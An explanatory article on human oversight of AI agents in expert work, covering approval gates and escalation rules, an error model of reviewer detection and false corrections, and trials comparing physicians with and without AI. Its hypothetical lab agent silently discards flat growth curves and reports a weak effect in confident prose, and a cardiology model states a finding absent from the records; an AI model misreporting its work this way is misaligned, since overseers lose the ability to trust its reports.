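# Human oversight and the reliability of AI outputs in expert work

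## What oversight of an AI agent consists of

Human oversight of an AI system is the work people do to notice and correct its mistakes. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) uses the term for any mechanism by which humans monitor, validate, intervene in or override what an automated system does. The European Union's AI Act requires oversight for high-risk systems, medical associations insist on it, and chatbot makers remind users to check the answers.

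AI agents have made oversight harder. An AI agent is a model that takes a goal, plans the steps towards it and carries them out with tools such as code, files or a web browser. A chatbot gives one reply, which its user can read and judge, but an agent may take dozens of steps, altering files and calling other programs, before its user sees anything that looks like a result. Physicians, programmers and scientists now give parts of their expert work to AI systems. Whether they can rely on the results depends on how often the model errs and on how the people and checks around it handle those errors. Researchers disagree, sometimes sharply, about which matters more.

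### An agent in the laboratory

Suppose a biologist wants to know whether a new compound slows the growth of yeast. She has grown yeast in 96 small wells, half of them with the compound. Through the day, an instrument recorded how cloudy each well became, which is a rough measure of how many cells it holds. She gives an agent the readings and asks for an answer. The agent throws out wells whose readings look faulty, fits a growth curve to each of the others, compares the two groups and writes a paragraph with a figure.

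The biologist specified hardly any of this, including how to identify faulty readings. If a well's cloudiness never rises, the sensor may have been bad, or the compound may have worked so well that nothing grew. An agent that discards every flat curve discards the best evidence for the compound, then reports a weak effect in good prose with no error message. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) calls the difference between what a user asks for and what an agent does the "goal-plan-execution gap". The agent has to interpret the goal, turn it into a plan and carry out the plan, and any of these steps can go wrong. Passi and Singh point out that users delegate discretion to an agent along with labour, as the biologist did when she left it to decide which wells were faulty.

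She can still act at several points. Before the agent starts, she can give it read-only access to the raw files and tell it that flat curves are meaningful. While it works, she can follow the trace, the record of its steps, and stop the agent. She can also require it to wait for her consent after it lists its exclusions. When it has finished, she can open the raw curves, count the wells and check whether the data support the paragraph.

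The halt is an approval gate, a point where an agent must stop until a person permits the next action. If she tires of approving every list, she can replace the gate with an escalation rule, which sets which outputs or actions go to a person, or to a more senior one. An example is "Ask me if you want to exclude more than three wells." With this rule, she has less to review, but the agent can exclude two important wells without asking her. The workflow's oversight structure consists of its gates and rules, who reviews, what the reviewer sees and what authority the reviewer has.

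People often use "human-in-the-loop" for all of this, but in the strict sense it means a design in which a person must act, usually by approving, before an output takes effect. *Humanwashing* (2026) quotes a typical looser definition, human input "at some level" of the decision process, and dismisses it as too vague to mean anything in practice. Mitchell and colleagues trace part of this vagueness to the term's history in three fields. In aviation the human in the loop was there to prevent unintended harm, in autonomous weapons to authorise an attack, and in machine learning to supply feedback for training.

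*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes the strict sense, a human *in* the loop, from two others. A human *on* the loop monitors the agent and steps in on exceptions. A human *over* the loop sets objectives and reviews overall performance, as the biologist would if she checked once a month how many analyses her group had to redo. It calls approving every action of an agent on a long task "impossible by construction" and recommends layering the three kinds of oversight according to the stakes. The practical choice is therefore usually at which few points the agent must wait for human approval.

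### Why a capable model can sit in an unreliable workflow

A model's capability can differ greatly from the reliability of the workflow that uses it. Capability is how well the model does a task on its own, before anyone checks the result. Reliability is how often the workflow's final output is correct, with more harmful errors given more weight.

Suppose the biologist has a strong model that gets 5 of 100 such analyses wrong. She is impressed, stops checking, and forwards everything to her collaborators, so all five wrong analyses go out. A colleague uses an older model that gets 15 of 100 wrong, but he has the agent plot every excluded well on a single page, which he checks before sending anything out. He catches and repairs 13 of the 15 and introduces no errors into the others. Only two wrong analyses go out, so his workflow is more reliable than hers, although his model is weaker.

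This example is generous to the colleague. He caught thirteen of the fifteen errors, which is a high rate of detection, and it took him a hundred inspections. If he had also changed four sound analyses into wrong ones, six wrong analyses would have gone out, and his inattentive neighbour would have done better than he did. Much of the dispute about oversight is over which version of the colleague is realistic.

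Engineers also measure the reliability of the agent alone, which is a different quantity. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) divide it into consistency (whether repeated runs give the same result), robustness (to reworded instructions or failing tools), predictability (whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success) and safety (how bad the failures are). They ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each task in two benchmarks, one of general assistant work and one of simulated customer service. Over those two years, capability rose rapidly but overall reliability improved only slightly. Calibration, the match between stated confidence and accuracy, clearly improved and rule violations became rarer, but consistency barely changed. The evidence is limited, because the customer-service benchmark had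 only 26 tasks left after faulty ones were removed.

These properties affect whether a reviewer can know where to look for errors. If the agent mishandles flat curves every time, the biologist can learn to check them, but she has no such guide if it fails on a random tenth of runs. Rabanser and colleagues likewise argue that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant when a human reviews its output as a "reliability backstop", but still be unacceptable when deployed on its own.

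### Three practices and four conditions

Passi and Singh, who did part of their fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, divide oversight into three practices according to when each happens.

Steering happens before the run and consists of configuration and guidance. Configuration sets which directories the agent may touch, how much computing time it may use and which actions need approval. Guidance can include background on the experiment, a jointly revised plan or a partial solution. Steering can prevent some failures entirely, because an agent without write access cannot overwrite the raw data. The difficulty is deciding how much guidance to give. The agent fills any gaps with its own assumptions, but a biologist who specifies too much has done the thinking herself and could as easily have written the code.

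Real-time monitoring takes place during the run and includes approval gates. It can catch early mistakes before they compound. If the agent mixes up the treated and untreated wells when it opens the files, for example, the error carries through every later step. But monitoring is difficult because the agent works faster than the person overseeing it can read, and it revises its plan as it goes.

Post-hoc auditing, which takes place after the run, is the practice discussed most in research and policy. It ranges from a glance at the final number to a reconstruction of every step behind it. Passi and Singh think checking only the output may be the shallowest form of oversight, since a wrong method can produce an acceptable number. An audit can also come too late if the collaborators have already ordered more of the compound.

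In their account, whether any of this helps depends on four conditions. The biologist needs knowledge, a realistic idea of what the agent can do and how it tends to fail, for instance that it may mistake a flat curve for a broken sensor. She also needs observation, the ability to see and interpret the relevant steps, here the list of excluded wells. Control is the power to direct the work, by forbidding exclusions or demanding a reason for each. Intervention means pausing, redirecting or undoing the work in time.

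Intervention depends on the other three. If an approval gate displays only "Analysis ready. Proceed?", the biologist has the formal authority to refuse but no grounds for doing so. She will approve, and the workflow will let through the same errors it did before a human was in the loop. Passi and Singh found that builders of the agents they observed tend to supply intervention and some control but neglect knowledge and observation, partly because a confirmation prompt is much easier to build than a usable account of what an agent has done. They give no error rates, so their framework doesn't show how many more mistakes a well-equipped reviewer would catch.

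### The case for structure

Those who think that whether outputs can be trusted depends on how oversight is structured start from the claim that failure is a normal part of delegated work. Passi and Singh concede that better agents will fail less often, but say they will never stop failing, because a plain-language goal always leaves room for an agent to do something its user did not mean. An agent that is nearly always right also makes its users less vigilant, so they are more likely to miss the remaining errors. If they are right, then however good models become, someone still has to decide in advance who checks what, with which information, and who may stop the work. Passi and Singh assign that task to the companies that build agents and the organisations that deploy them, and they object to leaving it to individual users.

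Mitchell and colleagues reject the objection that well-aligned systems will make vigilant oversight obsolete. They argue that it relies on advances nobody has yet demonstrated, and that a system flexible enough to serve users with conflicting needs will fail some of them. Neither group defends human-in-the-loop oversight as commonly practised. Mitchell and colleagues argue that having an overseer guarantees nothing, and that long use of agents weakens the skills oversight requires.

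Experiments lend the structural view some support. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) compared the usual arrangement, in which an AI system advises and a human decides, with one in which human and AI first judge each case independently and a human approves the final choice. The independent arrangement was more accurate, except for people whose own accuracy was no better than a coin flip. It kept its advantage in a comparison based on more than 50,000 human choices where the people being advised also received explanations. That work concerns single predictions rather than long agent runs, but it shows that the order of events alone affected accuracy.

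### The case for capability

The boldest arguments for the opposing view come from medicine. In *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla argue that AI alone is likely to provide better care in cognitive tasks than physicians, with or without AI. They write that once AI is consistently better than the human, a human who stays in the loop to correct its errors will probably make its performance worse. The text, from Khosla Ventures, is the opening of an essay that JAMA published in August 2026.

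When a reviewer who is less accurate than the model disagrees with it, the reviewer is more often the one who is wrong. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) attributes the resulting harm to two causes. One is algorithm aversion, the tendency to override an algorithm's advice even after learning that it is more accurate, which is strongest among highly trained experts. The other is the loss of skill among physicians who rely on AI. The essay cites the precedent of chess, where human-machine teams were the strongest players for some years, but by 2017 the machine alone had overtaken the best of them. Two of the essay's four writers have a financial stake: Neal Khosla heads the AI health company Curai, and Vinod Khosla has invested in it and in OpenAI.

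A milder form of the view holds that review adds little. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) combined human and AI judgements by picking, for each item, the answer with the higher calibrated confidence. The gain over AI alone was 0.4 percentage points. The AI was wrong and the human right on only 8.9% of items, so even a perfect rule for choosing between them could have gained at most 8.9 points.

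*Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which draws its lessons from policing, observes that meaningful oversight of a general-purpose system takes the time, attention and expertise that adopting the system was supposed to free. The paper presents this as a warning about human review as a safeguard, but someone who trusts the model could as easily take it as a reason to drop the review.

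Physicians have objected. John Whyte, the head of the American Medical Association, told Axios that physicians "have to be in the loop" (*Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, 2026). Wachter (2026) agrees in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* that AI will often outperform doctors on a curated set of facts, and that doctors may get in the way when they intervene, but he thinks the essay neglects what physicians bring beyond diagnosis and the choice of treatment. In a reply published on the same page, Emanuel and Baker-Butler say that keeping the physician in the loop will do more harm than good.

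Ranji, in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, instead questions how performance is measured. In a randomised trial in Kenyan clinics, AI support improved the documentation of diagnoses and treatment plans but did not change the rate of treatment failure. A model can therefore be better at the measurable task without making patients better off. The JAMA essay acknowledges that most of its evidence comes from simulated cases.

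### Each changes the value of the other

A third position denies that the two can be ranked in general. Its main support is a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, also cited in the JAMA essay. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that in this meta-analysis, the human-AI combination outperformed the human alone by 0.46 standard deviations where the human was stronger, and underperformed the AI alone by 0.54 where the AI was stronger. The same kind of human involvement therefore helped or hurt depending on the model it was paired with. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* adds, in a qualification that matters to the structural camp, that where the AI is stronger the human contribution has repeatedly been negative "unless the collaboration is deliberately designed".

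Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the exercise with generative AI and a much larger set of studies, and again found that combinations on average did worse than the better partner working alone. Combinations did better where the human and the AI divided the labour, but the analysis was exploratory and cannot show that the division caused the improvement. According to RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans*, Pranav Rajpurkar and Eric Topol have proposed a similar division for radiology, in which the AI and the radiologist have clearly separate roles instead of the AI acting as the radiologist's assistant.

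The escalation rule also depends on the agent. Suppose the biologist tells her agent to send her only the analyses it is unsure about. This rule is useful if the analyses it sends are the ones that are wrong. Rabanser and colleagues found that recent models had generally become better at telling their likely failures from their likely successes on customer-service tasks, but not noticeably better on general assistant tasks, and that some of the newest models had become worse at it. The same rule could therefore work well with one model and let errors through with another that gets just as many analyses right.

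## How model errors and reviewer errors combine

Three rates determine how a review like that of the biologist's colleague turns out.

The model error rate, p, is the share of outputs that are wrong before review. The detection rate, q, is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer catches and corrects. The false correction rate, f, is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer changes into wrong ones. In the less favorable version of the colleague's review, p is 15%, q is about 87% (13 out of 15), and f is about 5% (4 out of 85).

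An output can leave the review wrong in two ways. The model may have got it wrong and the reviewer failed to fix it, which happens to a share p(1 − q) of all outputs. Or the model got it right and the reviewer spoiled it, which happens to a share (1 − p)f. The residual error, E, is the sum of the two:

E = p(1 − q) + (1 − p)f

### When review helps

Without review, the share of wrong outputs is simply p, so review helps when E is smaller than p. That is the case when the reviewer repairs more outputs than he spoils, or pq > (1 − p)f. Rearranged, the condition is

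q/f > (1 − p)/p

The right-hand side is the number of correct outputs for every wrong one. If a model gets 19 outputs right for every one it gets wrong, the reviewer has to be more than 19 times as likely to fix a wrong output as to spoil a correct one.

Take a reviewer who corrects 60% of wrong outputs and spoils 2% of correct ones. His ratio is 30, so he helps as long as the model produces fewer than 30 correct outputs per wrong one. The break-even model error rate is f/(q + f), or about 3.2%. For every 1,000 outputs, his work comes out like this:

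| Model error rate | Wrong before review | Repaired | Spoiled | Wrong after review | Residual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 200 | 120 | 16 | 96 | 9.6% |
| 5% | 50 | 30 | 19 | 39 | 3.9% |
| 2% | 20 | 12 | 20 | 28 | 2.8% |

The reviewer is equally good in all three rows. With a better model, he has fewer errors to fix and slightly more correct outputs to spoil, and when the model's error rate is 2%, he introduces more errors than he fixes. As p approaches zero, E approaches f, so even with a perfect model, 2% of the outputs would be wrong because of the reviewer.

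This arithmetic underlies the JAMA essay's warning that a human who corrects a better AI will probably make it worse. Whether that happens depends on q and f, and a reviewer's accuracy when working alone doesn't determine either one. An expert who is less accurate than the model on every test can still improve its output if she changes only what she can prove wrong, because her f is then close to zero. But if she is nearly as accurate as the model and overrides it whenever they disagree, she may well make the output worse.

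### Measured rates

Researchers have measured these rates mostly for AI checkers, which are easy to run thousands of times. In *BiVerify* (2026), a language model checked its own answers to mathematical problems. It corrected 261 of 647 wrong answers (40.3%) and made 22 of 543 right answers wrong (4.1%), so the share of wrong answers fell from 54% to 34%. At those rates, checking reduces errors only when more than about 9% of the original answers are wrong. If the same rates held for a model that gets only 5% wrong, checking would raise its error rate to about 7%. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) calls this a base-rate effect.

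Weaker checks help only when the error rate is much higher. *When Self-Verification Hurts* (Guo, Liang and colleagues, 2026) derives the same break-even rule for questions about financial filings, scoring each answer by the facts it had to state. When three small open-weight models reread and revised their drafts, they recovered 8.1% of the missed facts and damaged 6.7% of the correct ones. At those average rates, a general instruction to check and revise improves a draft only if it has missed more than about 45% of the facts it should contain.

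q requires both catching an error and correcting it, so *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) writes q as the chance of flagging a wrong claim times the chance of then repairing it. It writes f as the chance of flagging a correct claim times the chance of then breaking it. Even an excellent detector can therefore achieve little if the repairs are poor. In *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026), a detector flagged 540 answers, of which 473 were wrong. Second attempts repaired 58 of the wrong answers and broke 50 of the 67 correct ones, for a net gain of eight.

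Tanveer (2026), in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, had one model solve 100 olympiad problems and then varied the reviewer. When the model reviewed itself, it rejected 85% of its wrong answers but also 35% of its correct ones, and its accuracy did not improve significantly. A reviewer from another model family rejected only 56% of the wrong answers and 2% of the correct ones. It raised accuracy from 52% to 64%, because twelve wrong answers were corrected and no correct ones were spoiled. In the terms used here, its f was zero, but its q was only 25%, since many of the answers it rejected came back wrong again. This was a small pilot with a single solver, so it can't settle how reviewers in general compare.

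Human experts can also notice an error without acting on it. In *EduPanel* (2026), researchers planted errors among an AI system's ratings of teaching videos and asked experts to check the ratings. The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct ratings. They then revised 21% of their own ratings where the AI was wrong and 17% where it was right, so most of the errors they noticed did not affect their final ratings.

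### A better model or a better review

An organisation that wants fewer wrong outputs can spend on the model or on the review. The derivatives of E give the value of a small improvement in each:

dE/dp = 1 − q − f

dE/dq = −p

For the reviewer above, dE/dp is 0.38, so cutting the model error rate by one percentage point cuts residual error by 0.38 points. This figure shrinks as review improves, because the reviewer would have caught many of the errors that a better model avoids. Raising the detection rate by one percentage point cuts residual error by 0.2 points if the model errs 20% of the time, and by 0.02 points if it errs 2% of the time.

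Nobody buys improvements by the percentage point, though, and one point is half of all the errors of a model that errs 2% of the time. A fairer comparison halves each kind of mistake in turn:

| Model error rate | Residual error now | Halve model errors | Halve missed errors (q = 0.8) | Halve false corrections (f = 0.01) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 9.6% | 5.8% | 5.6% | 8.8% |
| 5% | 3.9% | 3.0% | 2.9% | 3.0% |
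| 2% | 2.8% | 2.4% | 2.4% | 1.8% |

Halving the model's errors and halving the reviewer's misses have almost the same effect in every row, since both halve the term p(1 − q). The choice between them therefore depends on which takes less effort. With a weak model, either one lowers residual error much more than reducing false corrections does. With a strong model, reducing false corrections helps most. When the model's error rate is 2%, it is also the only one of the three changes that works better than dropping the review, which takes no effort and leaves residual error at 2%.

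*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that AI is driving the cost of carrying out measurable work towards zero, so that value shifts to what stays scarce, including verification. If that is right, a better model will increasingly be the cheaper way to reduce errors, and a reviewer will need a lower f to be worth the cost.

### When a missed error costs more

So far every wrong output has counted equally. But a reviewer of scans who misses a tumour usually does more harm than one who orders a needless follow-up. If a missed error does k times the harm of a false correction, the condition for review to help becomes

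kq/f > (1 − p)/p

When a missed error does 10 times as much harm as a false correction (k = 10), the break-even error rate for the same reviewer drops from 3.2% to 0.33%. If the model errs 2% of the time, 1,000 unreviewed outputs contain 20 missed errors, which do 200 units of harm, counting a false correction as one unit. After review, there are 8 missed errors and about 20 false corrections, which do about 100 units. Review increases the number of wrong outputs by about 40% but halves the harm. If a false correction were instead 10 times as harmful as a missed error, the reviewer would reduce harm only if the model erred more than 25% of the time. Two hospitals with identical models and reviewers could therefore rightly make opposite decisions about keeping the review, if the relative harm of the two kinds of error differs between them.

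The reviewer's time also affects the threshold. In an experiment with an AI reviewer, *Counting the Bandages* (2026) counted a full check of a draft as 27 minutes and an escaped error as a loss of 10 hours. With those values, even a check that catches every error and introduces none is worthwhile only when the error rate is above 4.5%.

### Two reviewers

Adding a second reviewer is the obvious remedy for a low detection rate, and breast-screening programmes have long had two radiologists read each mammogram. How much it helps depends on whether the two miss the same things. Suppose each misses 40% of errors. If one reviewer's miss has no bearing on the other's, both miss an error 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of the time. If their misses have a correlation of ρ, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means that they always miss the same errors, the joint rate for two reviewers who each miss a share m is

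m² + ρm(1 − m)

At ρ = 0.5 that gives 0.16 + 0.12 = 28%, so the second reviewer catches only half as many of the first one's misses as an independent reviewer would. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) applies this formula to AI systems that audit other AI systems. It also shows that a panel of n correlated reviewers is equivalent to n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. At a correlation of 0.5, even a very large panel is equivalent to no more than two independent reviewers.

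Two copies of one model make correlated errors because they share training data and blind spots. But errors can be correlated even when their sources are developed separately. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, programmers independently wrote 27 versions of a program, and the versions still failed together far more often than chance would predict. Eckhardt and Lee explained that this can happen because some inputs are hard for everyone. People and language models share at least one such difficulty. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that both have the most trouble detecting omissions in a chain of reasoning, presumably because a missing premise leaves nothing on the page to notice.

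When errors are rare, even a small correlation between them matters. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) describes a hypothetical hospital where clinicians are wrong in 9.5% of cases and a model in 7.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.71% of cases. In the example, both are wrong in 1.5%, about twice as many, though the correlation is only about 0.1. Hospitals will struggle to measure overlap this precisely. The paper proposes rejecting a model if joint errors exceed 1.2 times the independent rate, but by its own calculation, a model whose errors are truly independent of the clinicians' would pass that test in only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000.

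Models and clinicians also judge less independently when they work together. In one randomised trial, when the model answered after the clinician, it repeated every diagnosis on the clinician's list in 48% of sampled cases, compared with 3% when it answered first. The sample had only 58 cases, but the gap is large.

Each extra reviewer also makes false corrections. Suppose several reviewers with q = 0.6 and f = 0.02 check the work in turn and make mistakes independently. A model error rate of 5% falls to 3.9% after the first review, 3.5% after the second and 3.3% after the third. With more reviews it approaches 3.2% but never falls below it, because at that break-even rate each new reviewer spoils as many outputs as they repair.

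### Errors over many steps

If an agent's task has 20 necessary steps and the agent gets each right 99% of the time, independently of the others, the whole run succeeds with probability 0.99²⁰, or 82%. If a check after every step corrects 80% of errors and never spoils a correct step, the error rate per step falls from 1% to 0.2%, and the run succeeds 96% of the time.

That result depends heavily on the assumption that the check never changes a correct step to a wrong one. If it also spoiled 2% of correct steps, success would fall to 64%, well below the unchecked run. At this level of accuracy, a check on every step must keep f, the share of correct steps it spoils, under about 0.8% to help. An automated test that checks a file's length against a known value might achieve that, but a tired person approving the twentieth step of the hour might not.

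Agents often do worse on long tasks than they would if their errors were independent. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) treated a long task as roughly four short ones. One model solved 76% of short tasks, so with independent errors it would have solved 33% of long ones, but it solved only 22%. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) found that accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third of long runs to 0.44 in the last third. One error seems to lead to others, because an agent that has misread a file keeps working from the misreading. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey, therefore treats independent errors as a useful baseline, not an established law.

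A run is less likely to fail if the agent can recover from its errors. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) describe a run as clean, contaminated by an error, or permanently failed. In their illustration, a clean run has a 3% chance per step of picking up an error, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance per step of failing. If the agent never recovers, about a tenth of runs survive 100 steps. If it has a 25% chance per step of noticing and undoing the error, about six-tenths survive.

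They also examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems, using a language model to annotate them. The error typically entered about a fifth of the way through. In 72% of the runs, evidence in the record contradicted the error before the run ended, but in most of those no agent acted on it. Because they looked only at failures, their figures cannot show how often agents recover from errors. The figures suggest, however, that in many failed runs a reviewer could have found evidence of the error before the run ended.

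### Rates that move

The model's biggest simplification is treating q and f as fixed properties of a reviewer. Both depend on circumstances, including p. *Variation in Verification* (2025) paired 15 AI verifiers with 15 models whose answers they checked, and found that verifiers detected a smaller share of the errors made by better models. Strong models make subtler mistakes than weak ones, which contradict themselves in ways that are easy to spot. When errors are rare, human reviewers also pay less attention.

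A fall in the reviewer's detection rate can cancel the benefit of a better model. Suppose the model error rate falls from 5% to 3%, but the detection rate drops from 60% to 30% because the remaining errors are harder to see. Residual error then rises from 3.9% to 4.0%. The derivative dE/dp misses this effect because it holds the detection rate, q, constant.

The interface affects reviewers' accuracy both when the model is right and when it is wrong. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people used an AI assistant to help judge whether statements were factual. Some displays helped most when the assistant was right but hurt most when it was wrong, so overall accuracy did not improve. Showing only the search results and the evidence helped when the assistant was right and did no harm when it was wrong.

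Reviewers also catch more errors when they have more time, but with diminishing returns. The AI reviewer in *Counting the Bandages* caught a third of planted defects with a single lookup and needed nine to catch them all. Halving the time for each review therefore reduces detection by less than half, at least in a task like that one.

Incentives may be the hardest of these to fix. Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, assume that reviewers catch more errors when they make more effort, but would rather avoid the effort. If an employer pays a fixed sum for each correct output, effort raises a reviewer's pay only when the model has erred, so the return on effort falls in proportion to the model's error rate. In the simplest version of their analysis, the sum needed to keep reviewers catching 60% of errors is ten times as high when the model errs 2% of the time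 as when it errs 20% of the time. They prove that under any payment rule based on accuracy alone, the required pay grows without limit as the error rate approaches zero. Their analysis assumes that reviewers care only about money and effort, which is not true of most physicians. They propose planting errors and paying reviewers to catch them, so that the reward no longer depends on how often the model fails.

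*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) considers workers who can choose whether to use the AI at all. In its worked example, raising the AI's success rate by five points makes the output of some workers, who are fast at doing the task by hand but poor at checking, less valuable to their employer. With the better AI, they hand over the work and skip the check, although they would still have done the task more accurately themselves. Huang and colleagues chose the numbers to make such effects visible, so the example shows that a better model can make the final output worse, but not how often this happens.

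## Experts with AI compared with experts or AI alone

Few experiments record how often human experts correct a model's errors and how often they change its correct answers to wrong ones. Many more measure how well people do a task with AI and without it, and some also measure how well the AI does alone. If people with AI do worse than the AI alone, their involvement has made the output worse, whatever their detection and false correction rates were. On average, people with AI do worse than the AI alone in these experiments, and this is the best evidence for the capability view.

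### The meta-analyses

In October 2026, Vaccaro and colleagues combined 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. The papers measure performance in different units, such as percentages of correct answers, minutes or quality ratings, so the researchers converted every comparison to a common scale called Hedges' g:

g = J × (M₁ − M₂)/s

M₁ and M₂ are the average scores of the two groups, and s is the standard deviation within the groups, which measures how much individuals differ. J, slightly below 1, corrects for the tendency of small samples to exaggerate the difference. With 20 people in each group, J is about 0.98. If analysts without AI average 70 points, analysts with AI average 75, and the standard deviation is 10, then g is about 0.5.

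People with AI outperformed people without it (g = 0.53, 95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.61). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI did better than about 70% of those without. Vaccaro and colleagues also compared the combination with people or AI alone, whichever did better, using 171 results from the 54 experiments that had also tested the AI alone. The combination did worse (g = −0.35, 95% confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18).

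The pattern is older than generative AI. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) analysed 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023, mostly with earlier kinds of AI, and found that the combinations performed worse on average than the better of the human or the AI alone (g = −0.23). The two analyses share almost no studies, so one nearly replicates the other, though the same three people did both.

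The 2024 analysis also found gains where the human was the stronger partner and losses where the AI was. One of its experiments shows how this can happen. People worked with an AI that was right 73% of the time, both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at classifying pictures of birds. On the reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to accept its every answer. On the birds, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to overrule the AI. If so, when work moves beyond a reviewer's competence and she most wants help, her detection and false correction rates both get worse.

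The experiments differ greatly, so their average effect of −0.35 is a poor guide to the effect in any particular hospital or laboratory. I², which estimates how much of the variation among results reflects real differences between experiments rather than chance, is 93.8%. Excluding eight outlying experiments shrinks the average effect to −0.20, although it remains statistically significant.

The baseline also matters. The "better partner" is whichever scored higher in that experiment, and when the two are close, chance probably raised the winner's score a little, so the combination is compared with a slightly inflated score. This can't explain the losses where the AI is far ahead, but an organisation choosing between its experts and a model doesn't know in advance which will score higher.

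In the 2026 analysis, AI agents screened 15,495 records, read the promising papers and extracted the numbers. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage, which they call a sanity check. A second agent, from a different model family, also checked 30 at each stage. It agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the decisions on full papers, and it found no wrong mean, standard deviation or sample size. Finding no errors in 30 papers is compatible with errors in up to about 10% of all the papers, and Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that models from different families may make similar mistakes. Random extraction errors would mostly add noise, though, and are unlikely to have produced the same pattern that the researchers found by hand in 2024.

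For those who put structure first, the most interesting result is that dividing the labour between human and AI had an advantage (p = 0.031 for the comparison with the better partner). The evidence is weak because the researchers tested many features of the experiments without correcting for the number of tests, so one or two would probably have reached this level of significance by chance. In the 2024 analysis, division of labour made no significant difference.

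### Physicians with and without a model

The best-known medical trial of this kind is already dated. In late 2023, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 American physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases. All of them could use their usual reference sources, and half could also use GPT-4. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

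GPT-4's 92% is the share of available points it earned, not the share of diagnoses it got right. Graders gave points for each plausible diagnosis, for the findings that supported or opposed it and for sensible next steps, and the final diagnosis was worth only two points. This scoring probably favours a thorough writer, and GPT-4, unlike the physicians, didn't have to fit six cases into an hour. The researchers had also refined GPT-4's prompt, whereas 14 of the 50 physicians had used the chatbot at most once before. Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?* that a trial of this size can rule out a large benefit to physicians but not a modest one.

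Physicians with some training in using AI gained much more from it in a later trial in Pakistan, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*. All 58 physicians who finished the trial had received the training. Those with access to a language model averaged 71.4%, compared with 42.6% for those without it. The trial had no untrained group, so the training may not explain the difference from Goh and colleagues' result. The model alone still scored 11.5 percentage points higher than the physicians using it.

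In both trials, the model working "alone" still relied on human work. It received a written case that already included the history and test results. Someone had talked to a patient, decided what to ask and examine, and left out what seemed irrelevant. The trials show that a model can reason better than physicians once that work is done.

The trial most favourable to experts working with AI comes from cardiology. O’Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues (2026), in *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, used the records of 107 real patients with suspected inherited heart disease. For each patient, two general cardiologists each wrote an assessment, one with help from AMIE, an experimental Google system that ran on the now outdated Gemini 2.0 Flash. Specialists then judged both assessments without knowing which was which. They found clinically significant errors in 13.1% of the assessments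 written with AMIE and 24.3% of those written without it. Important content was missing from 17.8% of the assessments written with AMIE and 37.4% of the others.

In 6.5% of cases, the cardiologists also reported a hallucination, a statement with no basis in the records, that was probably clinically significant. In one case, AMIE described abnormal muscle tissue that no imaging report mentioned, and it withdrew the claim when the cardiologist asked about it. O'Sullivan and colleagues conclude that cardiologists identify most hallucinations, but their data can't establish this because the cardiologists could report only the hallucinations they noticed. Unnoticed hallucinations may have caused some of the errors that the specialists found in the assisted assessments.

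The trial also had no arm in which AMIE worked alone, so although it shows that AMIE improved the cardiologists' work, it doesn't show whether they improved AMIE's. One case suggests how they could have. AMIE had two conflicting measurements of how well a patient's heart was pumping and concluded that one must be wrong. A cardiologist checked the chart and found that both were right, because the patient had received treatment between the two tests. AMIE had no access to the test dates, so the cardiologist could catch this error without being the better diagnostician.

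### When the advice is wrong

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a trial later published in NEJM AI, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi's group in Lahore studied how physicians respond to errors in AI advice. All 44 participants had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered the critical evaluation of its output. They had 75 minutes for six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations if they wished. Half of the physicians were offered error-free recommendations and averaged 84.9%. The other half were offered recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases and averaged 73.3%.

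Both groups had ChatGPT, so the trial measures how much worse physicians did with wrong advice than with right advice. Some summaries misread this, including the newsletter AI-Rx, which called the drop a "reduction from AI exposure". The trial can't show whether physicians would have done better with no advice. The earlier Pakistani trial gives some reason to doubt that they would have, since physicians without a model averaged only 42.6% there, though scores from two trials are not strictly comparable. The later trial also doesn't show that the course was useless because, as Sánchez notes, everyone had taken it and there was no untrained group for comparison.

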